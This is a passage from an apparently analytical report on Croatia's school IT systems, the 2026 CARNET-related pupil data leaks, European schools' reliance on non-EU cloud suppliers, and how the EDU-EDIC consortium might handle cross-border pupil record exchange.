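The equipment is also ageing, and no national body is responsible for replacing it. CARNET (2026) explained in a reply to users' suggestions that the EU project paid for the equipment once and that CARNET has neither a mandate nor a budget to renew it. If a device breaks, the school's technician reports it to CARNET's helpdesk. If the helpdesk cannot solve the problem, the supplier, KING ICT, takes over while the device is under warranty. Once the warranty expires, the school has to find the money itself or ask its founder, usually a town or county.

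This could limit what Croatia gets out of EDU-EDIC. A laptop that a teacher received in 2021 will be seven years old in 2028, when a first shared service might be ready for a pilot. None of the consortium's four announced strands pays for classroom computers.

The network is in a better position because CARNET's membership agreement with schools makes it responsible for the equipment that connects the schools. For 2026, CARNET planned to raise the capacity of its link to GÉANT, the European research network, to 400 gigabits per second. It also planned to improve its data centres and spread its computing over several sites, so that if one failed, the others could keep the national systems running.

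### The class register and the systems around it

e-Dnevnik is probably the system that matters most to pupils and parents. CARNET develops and runs it, and nearly all of Croatia's roughly 1,300 primary and secondary schools use it. Teachers use it to record grades, absences, notes on pupils and the content of each lesson. e-Dnevnik gets its lists of pupils from e-Matica, the education ministry's central register, which shows who attends which school and class. Both systems depend on CARNET's infrastructure, as do the systems pupils use to apply to secondary schools and universities.

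Pupils and parents can also see the register's data in an app called CARNET data. According to its user guide (CARNET, 2024), the app is for pupils at schools that use e-Dnevnik and for parents who already have access to the register. Parents with several children choose a child from a menu, and teachers who are also parents can switch between the two roles.

The app has since gained more functions. Newer instructions from CARNET (2026) describe how parents can use it to request an appointment with the class teacher, and how it records when pupils leave school. Class teachers and their deputies handle the requests, while head teachers and specialist staff, such as school psychologists, can only view the data. Parents no longer have to phone the school, but the system now holds information about a child's movements, which would be more dangerous than a mathematics grade if someone misused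 it.

Messages between schools and families have moved to CARNET as well. CARNET (2025) announced that all primary and secondary schools would get Informativka, a messaging platform, at the start of the 2025/26 school year. Pupils, parents, teachers and head teachers can write to each other under rules that depend on their role. CARNET developed it from an older portal, CARNET Privacy, where schools manage the consents that data protection law requires. Messages are harder to protect than grades in one respect, because nobody can predict what a parent will write, and a note about a missed lesson may well mention an illness or a divorce.

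### Logins and learning platforms

Most pupils and teachers log in to these services with their AAI@EduHr identity. Srce, the University of Zagreb's computing centre, operates the central part of this login system. Each school is responsible for the accounts of its own pupils and staff, and CARNET hosts those accounts. Some services accept other logins too. CARNET's *Privacy Policy* lists four for the consent portal, including the one that citizens use for government services.

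A shared login has clear security benefits. When a pupil leaves a school, the school can close one account instead of ten, and an outside service does not need to store the pupil's password. But the service still needs some information about each user. A homework platform, for instance, needs a name, a school and whether the user is a pupil or a teacher. If it keeps that information, another copy exists outside the school.

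CARNET's own learning platforms include Loomen, where teachers set up online courses, and Edutorij, a library of digital teaching materials. Loomen holds much more personal data because it stores who takes a course and what they submit, including test answers. People can use much of a library like Edutorij without leaving any record of their schoolwork.

Even professionals find it hard to follow who is responsible for all this data. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published training material on Croatian education. The first topic listed in EDPB (2024) is where the data is and who is responsible for it. The material also covers problems with understanding basic data protection concepts. The data leak two years later affected half a million people.

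### The file that appeared in June 2026

On Sunday, 28 June 2026, Croatian media reported that someone had posted an encrypted file with data from the country's schools on an internet forum. The file was said to contain 563,509 unique records, according to Net.hr's *Procurila gomila podataka iz škola, izdali posebno upozorenje* (2026). The newspaper Jutarnji list later reported that the data was on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. Both reports could be right, since many such forums are on the dark web.

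CARNET's first public statement that evening said the records contained names, email addresses, school names and users' roles, such as pupil or teacher. *CARNET istražuje navodno curenje podataka više od 560 tisuća učenika i nastavnika* (2026), a report by the news agency Hina in Glas Slavonije, covered the statement. CARNET was still checking whether the data were genuine and how many people they covered.

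Croatia has roughly 450,000 primary and secondary pupils and 60,000 teachers. If the reported number is right and each record represents one person, the file could cover almost everyone in the school system. It would probably also include other staff or people who had already left.

CARNET found no sign that the leak had exposed passwords, and it did not ask users to change them. Ana Smoljo, its assistant director for digital identity, said unauthorised access to accounts was not possible, as Miličić (2026) reported for the English service of HRT, Croatia's public broadcaster. The education minister, Radovan Fuchs, said the leak had not compromised the central pupil database, grading, enrolment or the national school-leaving exams.

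Smoljo's statement was too strong. The leaked data made it easier to trick people into giving away their passwords, although they did not let anyone into an account directly. A criminal could write to a pupil by name, pretend to be the pupil's school and ask for a login. Both CARNET and the data protection authority, AZOP, warned of this kind of phishing. The timing made it worse, because in late June many families are waiting for messages about secondary school places.

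### Which system the data came from

The public still does not know where the leaked data came from. The fullest early account is Furjan's (2026) article *Skandal* in the newspaper Glas Slavonije. CARNET had brought in independent forensic experts, whose preliminary finding was that the data was not taken from any CARNET service. The records had features suggesting that they came from a third party's systems. CARNET did not name the third party or explain what the features were.

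The file's contents give little indication of where the data came from, because almost any service for schools would keep its users' names, email addresses, schools and roles. The data could have come from one company that worked for all schools, or someone could have compiled the list from several sources.

If the preliminary finding is right, the leak did not come from CARNET's own servers, but CARNET may still bear some responsibility. A third party with data on more than half a million people in Croatian schools quite possibly got them under a contract with a public body. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection,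 so it can share the blame for a leak at a supplier it did not check properly.

AZOP opened an urgent inquiry into CARNET on its own initiative and said it would extend the inquiry to other data controllers or processors if it found a connection. Miljuš (2026) reports in *U istragu o curenju podataka uključila se i SOA* that SOA, the Croatian intelligence agency, was also involved in the investigation. SOA's involvement shows how seriously the state took the leak, but it is not evidence that a foreign government was behind it.

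The forensic work was still going on when Bačan (2026) returned to the case on 6 July in *Roditelj učenika tvrdi da je alarmirao nadležne*. As of early December, neither CARNET nor AZOP appears to have published a final finding on the source of the data or who was responsible.

### Warnings and the question of blame

Bačan's article in Jutarnji list reported that a pupil's parent claimed to have alerted the authorities before the scandal broke. This is potentially the most serious allegation in the case, because somebody could have prevented the leak if the parent described the same weakness that later led to it. A warning about a different system would not explain the leak, though it would still be evidence of how the authorities treat such reports. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether the warning concerned the same weakness until investigators name the source of the data.

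The confirmed timeline is much shorter. The ministry said it learned of the file on the morning of 28 June and became involved at once. CARNET informed the public that evening, after the media had done so.

The opposition party Most argued that the leak was part of a wider failure by institutions. It said that each time an institution is hacked, the public finds out late or from somebody else, and there are no real sanctions. Parents had a right to know what had happened, according to Net.hr's *Nakon curenja podataka iz CARNET-a* (2026), which reported the criticism. CARNET said it had started its incident procedure as soon as it learned of the file. It promised to inform users of every confirmed fact but would not give details during the analysis.

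Most was right that people first heard of the leak from the media. On the known timeline, though, CARNET's delay was a matter of hours, and an organisation needs some time to check whether a file is genuine. The criticism that CARNET was late would be much stronger if the parent's account proved correct.

AZOP added to the pressure by pointing out that it had not received an official report of a data breach. Under the GDPR, a controller has 72 hours from learning of a breach to report it if it could put people at risk. If CARNET learned of the file on the same morning as the ministry, its deadline was the morning of 1 July and had not passed when Furjan reported AZOP's remark early on 30 June. Another organisation may have had the duty to report instead. The missing report therefore did not yet prove that anyone had broken the law.

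The complaint about sanctions was premature two days after the leak, but it is more convincing now that more than five months have passed with no sign of a published penalty. Croatian law also exempts state bodies such as the ministry from data protection fines, so AZOP could not have fined the ministry even if it had found the ministry at fault.

### A second incident in December

On 4 December 2026, CARNET announced another incident, this time at an external supplier. It affected 24,545 users, as reported in HRT's *Sigurnosni incident u CARNET-u, kompromitirani podaci 24.545 korisnika* (2026). Of these, 12,926 were pupils, 5,396 were teachers, 5,394 were parents, and 829 were head teachers and specialist staff.

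This was less than a twentieth of the number of records reported in June, but the data were more sensitive. Besides names, email addresses, usernames and roles, the database contained each person's OIB, the identification number that Croatians use with the tax office, banks and employers. A pupil can change a password but normally keeps the same OIB for life. The database did not include passwords, grades, home addresses or phone numbers.

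It also held the OIBs of about 7,300 people who had no user account. Including them, the incident affected nearly 32,000 people. CARNET has not explained publicly why a supplier needed these people's identification numbers. There may be a good reason, for example if the company was preparing accounts for them. But this should be one of AZOP's first questions, because a company cannot leak data it never received.

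CARNET stressed that the incident happened in the supplier's internal infrastructure and did not affect CARNET's own systems and services. The supplier had not confirmed that anyone had copied the data out of its system. CARNET demanded a full account from the company and said it would take legal action once it had established the facts.

CARNET gave the public much more detail than in June, including exact numbers for each group. It also reported the incident to AZOP and wrote to the affected users by email and through Informativka. This was easier than in June because CARNET knew which database was involved. HRT's report does not give the date of the incident, so it is unclear how quickly the supplier told CARNET or how quickly CARNET told the people affected.

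The two cases probably involve different databases. The June records included the user's school but no OIB, while HRT's list of the December data includes the OIB but not the school. It is not known whether the same company was behind both. In both cases CARNET pointed to systems other than its own, although for June that was only a preliminary view.

### One operator, many copies

CARNET estimated that the December incident affected about 1.75% of users, which implies a total of about 1.4 million users. Many of these users must be parents. The total is more than a third of Croatia's population, and few Croatian organisations hold data on so many people.

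There is a good case for this concentration, because CARNET can employ several security specialists to protect every school at once, while a village school cannot employ even one. CARNET also runs the National CERT, which responds to cyberattacks across much of the country. CARNET's *National CERT Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 1,513 incidents and a 35.9% rise in reports. It attributes the rise to greater public awareness, though an increase in attacks could have the same effect. The team sees far more attacks than any school does, and what it learns from an attack on one school can help it protect the others.

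Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,300 schools each keep data on 400 people in their own system, and each system has a 2% chance of leaking in any year. On average, 26 schools leak every year and expose 10,400 people. If the data on all 520,000 people were instead in one safer central system, with a 0.5% chance of leaking in any year, the average would fall to 2,600 people a year. But about once in 200 years, a leak would expose all 520,000 people at once.

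On these numbers, the central system is clearly better, even though its worst case is far worse. It is also a more attractive target, so its operator has to be much better at security than a school to keep the same level of risk.

Once copies of the data leave the central system, pupils could be worse off than before, even if the central operator never makes a mistake. Suppose ten suppliers each receive the full list of users, and each has a 1% chance of a leak in any year. The chance that at least one of them leaks is then almost 10% a year. That exposes about 50,000 people a year on average, nearly five times as many as when every school looked after its own data.

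Not all real suppliers receive the full list, and the one involved in December had data on only a small share of users. But both incidents of 2026 fit this pattern better than they fit an attack on a central database. If CARNET's account of them is correct, stronger protection for e-Dnevnik would not have prevented either incident.

Countries that share a service through EDU-EDIC could face the same problem on a larger scale. The consortium would have more money for security than CARNET does, but a single leak could expose pupils in eight countries, and each country might bring its own suppliers.

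Giving suppliers less data is the more useful protection. A company that runs a homework platform may need to recognise a returning pupil, but it rarely needs the pupil's OIB. CARNET could instead send each supplier a different random code for each pupil, so that nobody could easily combine two suppliers' leaked files. Someone, probably CARNET, would still have to keep the table that links the codes to pupils, and that table would need better protection than anything else CARNET holds.

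## Shared services and dependence on non-EU suppliers

CARNET can decide how much data a small supplier receives, but it has much less influence over a company like Microsoft. Two areas of EDU-EDIC's work, digital infrastructure and support for EdTech, address this imbalance. How much either can help depends on which parts of a school's technology come from outside the EU, and on what could go wrong with them.

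### Where schools depend on foreign firms

A pupil who writes an essay on a school laptop uses several layers of technology at once, and different organisations control them.

| Layer | Croatia | Examples from other founders | Reliance on non-EU firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devices | Laptops and tablets from e-Schools | Chromebooks with Google's operating system in many Dutch schools | High |
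| Cloud hosting | CARNET's data centres for e-Dnevnik, Microsoft's for Office365 | A public education cloud for national services in the Netherlands | Mixed |
| Login | AAI@EduHr | Entree Federatie, a Dutch public service | Low |
| Office and classroom software | Office365 Edu, Loomen | Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace | High |
| Learning material | Croatian publishers, Edutorij | Mostly established Dutch publishers in the Netherlands | Low |

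Comparable figures for the eight countries are scarce, so the last column is a rough judgement. For cloud hosting in Europe as a whole, the market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated the share of European providers at about 15% in 2025, compared with about 70% for Amazon, Microsoft and Google together.

Croatia depends less on non-EU suppliers than it may appear from the table, because its pupils log in to Microsoft's software with Croatian accounts. If CARNET replaced the software, half a million people could keep their existing accounts, whereas a country whose schools use Google or Microsoft accounts for everything would have to replace the login as well.

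### What could go wrong

A supplier might stop providing a service because of a technical failure, a bankruptcy or a political order. No European school system seems to have lost Microsoft or Google in a political dispute. In the nearest documented case, the Danish data protection authority banned the municipality of Helsingør in July 2022 from using Google's school software on its Chromebooks, because the municipality had not properly assessed the risks to pupils' data. Thousands of pupils started the school year without their usual computers. The authority suspended the ban in September to give the municipality time to fix the problems.

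The Danish municipality of Helsingør had no alternative to Google's services ready, and would have had the same problem if Google had switched them off. In January 2024 the Danish data protection authority issued an order to 53 municipalities. It found that they had no legal basis for passing pupils' data to Google for some of the company's own purposes, such as developing new features. Google agreed to change its contract, and the schools kept their Chromebooks.

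A separate risk is that US authorities can demand data from American companies under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, even if the data is stored in Europe. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French citizens' data, but said it had not happened so far.

There seems to be no public case of US authorities obtaining European pupils' records in this way, but the possibility has influenced policy. In November 2022 the French education ministry told parliament that it had asked schools to stop further rollout of the free versions of Microsoft's and Google's office software, partly because of data transfers to the United States. The EU approved a new legal basis for such transfers in 2023, which weakened the ministry's argument but did not change the CLOUD Act. Encryption offers some protection if the school system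 alone holds the keys, because the supplier can then hand over only unreadable files, but the supplier's search and AI functions usually stop working on those files.

Schools have more experience with the third risk, a supplier's power over prices and terms. Google used to give educational institutions unlimited free storage, but in 2021 it announced a limit of 100 terabytes per institution, with more for those that paid. That is 200 gigabytes per pupil for a school of 500, but it would be only 0.2 gigabytes per pupil if a national agency held one account for 500,000. Countries that buy together therefore need terms written for large groups, or they could end up with less storage per pupil than a single school.

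### The Austrian rulings on Microsoft

Suppliers also use their power over terms to decide what data they collect. In June 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed two complaints about Microsoft 365 Education with the Austrian data protection authority. The authority found against Microsoft in both cases, as noyb (2026) reported.

The first concerned a parent who wanted to know what data Microsoft held. According to Techzine's *Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR*, Microsoft referred him to the school, which could tell him very little because it had no access to Microsoft's data. In October 2025 the authority ruled that Microsoft had violated the right of access. Headlines such as The Star's *Microsoft found to be breaching data privacy in Austrian schools* (2025) focused on another finding, the illegal tracking of pupils.

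The second decision, dated 21 January 2026, dealt with that tracking. Microsoft had stored small files called cookies on a pupil's device without consent. According to noyb, Microsoft stated in its documentation that these cookies are used to analyse behaviour and serve advertising. The authority gave the company four weeks to stop using cookies that were "not technically necessary", AFP reported. Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was responsible for the product in Europe, but the authority found that the American parent company made the relevant decisions.

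noyb is a party to the case and not a neutral source, but Digital Policy Alert's *Austria*, an entry in a policy tracker, gives a similar account of the cookie decision. Microsoft told AFP that it was reviewing the decision and that its product met data protection standards. The order to stop tracking covered only the pupil who had complained. The deadline passed in February 2026, and it is unclear whether Microsoft challenged the decision or changed the product for other schools.

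Both the school and the Austrian education ministry said they had not known about the cookies. That should worry CARNET more than Microsoft's nationality does, because a ministry could just as easily overlook the same cookies from a European company. A laboratory shared by the eight countries could detect such cookies from any supplier by recording what data each product sends back.

### How Dutch schools negotiate together

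Dutch schools deal with these suppliers without an institution like CARNET to buy for them. OECD's *The Netherlands* explains that the constitution protects schools' independence and that they choose and pay for their own software. A school with 300 pupils has little power to negotiate with Google, so many school boards belong to SIVON, a cooperative through which they buy technology and press suppliers for better data protection.

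A privacy assessment had found serious risks in Google's school software, and in 2021 the Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using it unless Google solved the problems before the new school year. SIVON and SURF, the equivalent cooperative for universities, negotiated jointly with Google, which agreed in July to process the data from its main school services only on the schools' instructions and for agreed purposes. A similar arrangement for Chromebooks followed in 2023.

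Dutch schools kept the product and got better terms. The Danish municipalities needed a ban, a formal order and about three more years to get comparable changes. The authority's warning probably helped the Dutch negotiators as much as the size of their cooperative did, since Google risked losing most of a national market within weeks. If EDU-EDIC wants the same result, its members must be willing to stop using a product.

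Other Dutch services come from Kennisnet, the public agency for technology in schools. In its annual report for 2025, it listed reducing dependence on big technology companies as a goal. Kennisnet runs the national login and hosts its services in a shared education cloud, which it said was available 100% of the time that year. With SIVON, it offers schools a secure internet connection in which each school board has its own firewall. Another service helps schools with data processing agreements, the contracts that set out what a supplier may do with pupils' data.

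Kennisnet, SIVON, the school councils and the ministry also have a joint programme to pursue schools' interests in the market. One of its tools is Edu-V, a set of agreed standards that lets products from different companies work together. The OECD's *Quality and innovation in the EdTech and education materials markets* describes such standards as a way to help smaller competitors enter the market and give schools more choice.

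The Dutch model still has gaps. Kennisnet met its targets for 43 of 47 activities in 2025, and strengthening the education cloud was one of the four that fell short. The agency also faced budget cuts. Public coordination has also not ended dependence on Google and Microsoft, which increasingly compete with Dutch EdTech firms.

Large domestic suppliers can be a problem too. The OECD cites an estimate that the big publishers hold more than 80% of the Dutch market for learning materials. The Dutch competition authority has published a draft study of digital materials in secondary schools, and a member of parliament asked whether it showed that the market worked badly and needed more public direction. Tielen (2026) responded in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Beckerman over het Marktonderzoek Digitale Leermaterialen* by pointing to earlier research, including an evaluation of the law on free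 textbooks. That evaluation found that digital materials had raised costs for schools because pupils need devices to use them.

### What EDU-EDIC could do

Croatia already has a central buyer in CARNET, but its market is small. The eight founders together have about 170 million inhabitants, more than forty times as many as Croatia.

The simplest way to use that size would be to set common requirements, for example that a product collect no data for advertising and let schools export all their files in an open format. Microsoft could keep supplying Croatian schools, but on stricter terms. Of the possible responses, this is the closest to what EDU-EDIC has announced, since its infrastructure strand includes common standards and shared rules.

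Joint purchasing would go further, because the countries would also negotiate a price and sign a contract. The European Commission does not list it among the activities, although BRF reported hopes of a stronger position in tenders. A joint contract could lower prices without making Europe more independent, because a large discount from Microsoft, for example, would give eight countries even less reason to try alternatives.

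With shared hosting, public institutions or European companies would run the servers, which reduces the risk of access under the CLOUD Act as long as no American company controls the data. The Commission has announced "secure digital infrastructures", and Mînzatu named cloud infrastructure as an area for pooling expertise, but neither amounts to a promise of a shared data centre. CSC, Finland's state-owned IT centre for science and education, has recommended connecting and expanding existing systems rather than building new central ones. CARNET and CSC could, for instance, store encrypted backups for each other, so that a fire in Zagreb would not destroy the only copy of Croatia's school records.

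Anyone can read, change and run open-source code. CARNET's course platform Loomen is based on Moodle, an open-source system from Australia. If the company behind Moodle closed or raised its prices, CARNET could keep running its copy and hire someone else to maintain it. It could not do this with Microsoft's office software. But someone has to pay for the maintenance, and EDU-EDIC has so far announced only cooperation with open-source communities.

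Much of the European work on open source may instead happen in the digital commons consortium. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy founded it, according to the European Commission's *Commission to launch Digital Commons EDIC to support sovereign European digital infrastructure* (2025). France and the Netherlands could bring the consortium's software into EDU-EDIC. Croatia would not need to join the digital commons consortium to benefit, because an open licence lets outsiders use the code.

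The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2025) 1839* (2026) sets aside €10 million in 2027 for digital infrastructure for schools and training institutions, and the EU would cover the full cost of selected projects. EDU-EDIC is an obvious candidate. Even the full €10 million, however, would be about a sixtieth of the budget of the Dutch national programme for digitalising education. It could pay for testing and a few shared components, but hardly for a European alternative to Microsoft 365.

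### Support for small EdTech companies

Most European companies that could offer alternatives are very small. In a 2022 survey by the European Edtech Alliance, an industry association, just over 60% of companies had ten or fewer employees. The share was the same in 2024, according to Bett's *Mapping the EdTech Ecosystem*. EmpowerED, an EU-funded project on the sector, found that these companies also depend more than most on selling to institutions. A firm with eight employees may have to pay salaries for a year while it waits for a school system to decide whether to buy.

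The Netherlands has one of the more active EdTech sectors in the EU. Industry figures cited by the OECD show that it grew from 406 companies in 2021 to 475 in 2024, and from 2,500 to 11,000 full-time jobs. Some of the growth in jobs is probably due to better counting, since the average company would otherwise have grown from 6 to 23 employees in three years while the sector's total value rose by less than 40%. The OECD notes that even in this market, new companies struggle to compete with Google and Microsoft, which offer schools whole platforms of connected services.

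Common standards could help such companies more than subsidies. Suppose it costs a company €20,000 to connect its reading app to one country's login system. Connecting to all eight countries' systems would cost €160,000, and a firm of this size may never earn back the €20,000 it spends in each of the smaller ones. With a common connection, it might pay €20,000 once, plus the cost of translation.

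The EU is also offering direct support through its EdTech Accelerator, which is separate from EDU-EDIC and for which the Commission has budgeted €2.7 million. Organisations that wanted to run the accelerator could apply from 21 April to 1 October 2026, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU launches new set of open calls under DIGITAL* (2026). The chosen organisers will then hold three rounds of applications for companies, so a Croatian start-up will probably have to wait until 2027 to apply.

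At least 20 companies are to receive money for pilots in schools or training centres, plus a 12-month programme of mentoring and business advice. Επιτροπή Ερευνών Π.Ι.'s *DIGITAL-2026-SKILLS-10-EDTECH* (2026), a copy of the call on a Greek university's website, sets out the conditions. Each company can get up to €150,000, and at least 60% of the budget must go to the companies. That minimum is €1.62 million, or €81,000 each if 20 companies share it equally. Even the entire budget of €2.7 million would not cover the maximum grant for 20 companies.

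A sum like €81,000 can pay for a pilot, but a successful pilot does not guarantee sales. A company in the Netherlands can sell to one school at a time, whereas a company in Croatia whose product competes with one of CARNET's free services may have almost no customers unless CARNET adopts it. EDU-EDIC could help by publishing pilot results in a common format, so that CARNET could rely on a good test in Slovenia without repeating it. Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU technology funding, already links the accelerator to the planned €10 million for school infrastructure.

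### Objections to technological sovereignty

Schools use Microsoft's and Google's products largely because they work well and fit together, so switching to European replacements could leave teachers with worse tools. Teachers will notice if a document takes twice as long to open during a lesson. Supporters can reply that public bodies can start with logins and the hosting of school records, which teachers hardly notice, rather than with classroom software. Kennisnet's record suggests that a public agency can run such systems reliably, although Kennisnet reported the availability figure itself and its services are far less complex than an office suite for millions of users.

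Switching is also expensive, as the Dutch education ministry has warned. One day of training for each of Croatia's roughly 60,000 teachers would take about 300 years of full-time work in total. Schools that use Microsoft's free basic version would not save any licence fees by switching. These costs are a strong argument against a quick replacement, but a weaker one for doing nothing, because leaving one company's system gets harder with every year of lessons and documents added to it. CARNET could prepare for a switch without making one, for example by testing every year whether it can export all files and open them in other software.

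Economists may worry that "sovereignty" becomes a euphemism for favouring local companies. International trade rules give American suppliers access to many public contracts in the EU, so a consortium could not simply exclude a company for being American. It could require suppliers to keep pupils' data out of reach of foreign authorities, which some American companies might be unable to promise. Such a rule is easier to defend if it covers only sensitive data. European suppliers do not necessarily offer a fair deal, and Kennisnet itself is wary of the dominant position of publishers and some EdTech companies. Open standards make it easier to replace any supplier, European or not.

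Even a service built and hosted in Europe would run on foreign chips. Most pupils would open it on a device with an American operating system, and its AI functions might depend on an American or Chinese model. Complete independence is therefore unrealistic for a school consortium, but some dependencies are more urgent than others. CARNET's existing servers would keep working for years if a chip maker stopped selling to Europe, whereas teachers could lose access to their documents the same day if Microsoft closed an account.

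By that standard, office software is Croatia's most exposed layer and would be the hardest to replace. Regularly backing up teachers' and pupils' files to CARNET's own servers, with simple open-source software to edit them, would be much cheaper than a full replacement. Schools could then keep teaching while CARNET looked for another supplier, though the backup would not address tracking or prices.

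## Exchanging pupil data between institutions and countries

CARNET could back up pupils' files on its own, but to move a pupil's record to a school abroad it would need an agreement with the other country. EDU-EDIC's data strand deals with such agreements. A lack of common data standards can also make it harder for students to have their qualifications recognised, according to the European Digital Education Hub's *EDEH Interoperability Squad Output* (2023).

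### One pupil, two school systems

Suppose that Ana Kovačić, aged 12, finishes sixth grade at a primary school in Zagreb and moves to Ljubljana over the summer. Today her parents would probably take a paper certificate to the new school. The two countries do not seem to have an electronic service for such transfers, so the following steps are hypothetical.

The Slovenian school first has to identify Ana in the Croatian system. Her parents supply her name, date of birth and OIB, and the Croatian system should return exactly one match. The school can't use Slovenia's own register to identify her, because Slovenia uses a different personal number. A search by name alone could easily go wrong, because the Slovenian alphabet has no ć. A secretary might type Kovačič instead of Kovačić and find nobody, or another girl.

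Both schools then need a legal basis under the GDPR, the old one to send the data and the new one to receive it. They should list the data they may exchange for Ana's enrolment. For public schools, the legal basis is usually a task that national law gives them. Parental consent is a weak alternative, because parents who need a school place can hardly refuse. The GDPR allows data to move freely within the EU, but the old school still could not send Ana's record if Croatian law did not let it disclose the record for enrolment. Her parents would then have to request a copy and pass it on themselves.

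The new school's request identifies Ana, the school and the data the school needs. The request could go to a single Croatian address, since e-Matica already shows which school she attended. Croatia returns either the record or a refusal with a reason. The main danger is a false request from someone pretending to work at a Slovenian school. Even a genuine request is sensitive, because it reveals where a child now lives. If a court has barred a parent from contact with the child, the old school must be able to hide the request from that parent.

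Next, Croatian software converts the record into a common format, and Slovenian software converts it into the fields the new school uses. Both countries grade from 1 (fail) to 5 (excellent), so the numbers can stay as they are. The table shows how part of Ana's record might look afterwards.

| Croatian record | Slovenian record | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matematika: 4 | Matematika: 4 | Copy the grade |
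| Priroda (nature): 5 | Naravoslovje (science): 5 | Copy, with a note that the syllabus differs |
| Hrvatski jezik (Croatian): 5 | No equivalent | Keep as a Croatian result, not as a grade in Slovenian |
| Vjeronauk (religious education): 5 | No equivalent | Do not send |
| Sixth class completed | Seventh class completed | Check her age; the school decides |

The pupil's class, in the last row, is the easiest entry to get wrong. Slovenian children start school in the calendar year in which they turn six, but Croatian children born after March normally start a year later. Ana was born in October, so pupils her age in Ljubljana are about to enter the eighth class. If the software moved her from the sixth class to the seventh, she would be a year behind them. If it added an extra year for every pupil, it would place children born from January to March a year too high.

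Vincent-Lancrin, an education analyst at the OECD, distinguishes technical standards from semantic ones, and interoperability needs both. A technical standard lets the Slovenian computer open the file, while a semantic standard makes clear what "Priroda: 5" means. Neither makes a 4 from a strict teacher equal to a 4 from a generous one. *Building data wisdom, one school at a time* (2026), a newsletter from the EU-funded project SCHOOLWISE, points out that schools often interpret data inconsistently even within one country.

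Before the Croatian system sends the record, it and the Slovenian system check each other's certificates, which are digital proofs of identity from a trusted issuer. The Croatian system then encrypts the record so that only the Slovenian system can open it. The complete file should arrive in Ljubljana. If a certificate has expired, the transfer stops, and a busy secretary may then send the grades as an ordinary email attachment.

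The new school also has to check that the record is authentic. The Croatian system attaches an electronic seal, which it calculates from the file's contents with a secret key, and the Slovenian system checks the seal with a matching public key. If anyone has changed a single 4 to a 5, the check fails. But the check cannot detect a grade that a teacher entered incorrectly, and anyone who stole the secret key could seal false records. Converting the file for the Slovenian system also changes it, so the school should keep the sealed original with the converted copy.

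Both sides log which employee requested the record, when, and which types of data the employee received. A parent who suspects that somebody looked up their child's record without good reason can then ask for an investigation. The log is of little use if it identifies only the school, or if nobody reads it. It should also leave out the grades, so that it doesn't become another copy of the record.

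Finally, the new school keeps what it needs to teach Ana and deletes the rest, and any server in between deletes its temporary copy. The original stays in Croatia, where schools must keep their main pupil registers permanently. Deletion usually fails because people forget about copies, such as a backup or a file in a secretary's downloads folder.

### Which systems already exist

Most of these steps would not need new technology. Schools and universities already use systems that could handle parts of the transfer, though few were designed for pupils as young as 12.

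| System | Possible role in Ana's transfer | Main use today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National login federations, such as AAI@EduHr | Confirm that an employee belongs to a school | Schools and universities |
| eduGAIN | Accept that login in another country | Mostly universities and research |
| European Learning Model | Describe subjects and results in a common format | Mostly higher education, vocational training and adult learning |
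| OneRoster | Exchange class lists and enrolments | Schools |
| Edu-V | Set rules for exchange with software suppliers | Dutch schools, still being introduced |
| OSO | Send a pupil's report to the next school | Dutch schools |
| EU Digital Identity Wallet | Let a parent show a sealed certificate | New; education pilots have focused on diplomas and other qualifications |

EDU-EDIC does not appear to have named any of these systems. In its launch texts, the European Commission promises common standards and secure exchange but does not specify the standards.

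eduGAIN connects national login federations, so a researcher from Zagreb can use a service in Finland with a Croatian account. GÉANT supports work on eduGAIN, on a student login called MyAcademicID and on digital credentials. A login alone would not be enough for Ana's transfer, because Croatia would also need to know whether the employee is allowed to request records. A school cook may have a valid account too.

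The European Learning Model is the EU's common vocabulary for describing courses, results and qualifications. It is the most obvious candidate for the translation step, because a certificate that follows it can carry an electronic seal. The two countries would still have to add school subjects and agree on what each one means.

Much of the European work so far concerns universities. GÉANT's education task force met in Delft in September 2025 to discuss interoperability. According to the invitation, *Joint TF-EDU&eduXS meeting*, higher education projects too often work in isolation. A month earlier, a consortium working for the Commission recommended ways for universities to harmonise their digital processes, according to Agence Europe's *Consortium commissioned by European Commission publishes recommendations for digital interoperability framework*. Universities had good reason to start before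 schools, since many of their students spend a term abroad and adults can request their own records. A system for schools also has to deal with parents, custody and children who cannot yet manage an account.

The Dutch school service OSO is the best evidence that electronic transfers can become routine. Kennisnet reports that nearly all Dutch primary and secondary schools use it to pass on a pupil's educational report. All primary and secondary schools also use a separate register, which records which suppliers may exchange data on a school's behalf and now supports nine services. EDU-EDIC could copy this separation of transfer service and register, although OSO operates under one country's laws and in one language.

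Edu-V has progressed more slowly. In 2022 the Dutch growth fund gave Edu-V, a ten-year programme, €34 million, according to Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training. In 2025 Kennisnet had to postpone moving one of its services to the new Edu-V standard because too few suppliers had connected. For another service, it let small suppliers upload a simple file instead of implementing the whole standard. Croatian firms with a handful of employees would probably need a similar option.

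France's own framework for school software includes OneRoster and a standard for connecting learning tools to platforms, according to 1EdTech's *Open standards strengthen national education systems while enabling French edtech to scale*. 1EdTech publishes both standards, so it has an interest in their success. It is also preparing a version of OneRoster adapted to French needs. This may help French schools, but if each of the eight countries gets its own version, Ana's file could fail to open properly even if Zagreb and Ljubljana both use OneRoster.

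The EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026, could remove some of this work. Ana's parents could store a sealed certificate in the wallet and show it to the new school, which would not have to send Croatia a request. But using the wallet is voluntary, and national rules will affect whether a parent can hold documents for a child, so schools would need a second route for families without a wallet.

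The Slovenian school needs a reliable list of the institutions that may issue certificates so that it can check those presented from a wallet. EUROPEUM's blockchain infrastructure could publish such a list without storing any grades. The European Commission reports that Croatia, Slovenia, Belgium, Greece and Spain are members of EUROPEUM. Finland, France and the Netherlands are not, so EDU-EDIC might prefer an ordinary public register.

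### A central database or direct exchange

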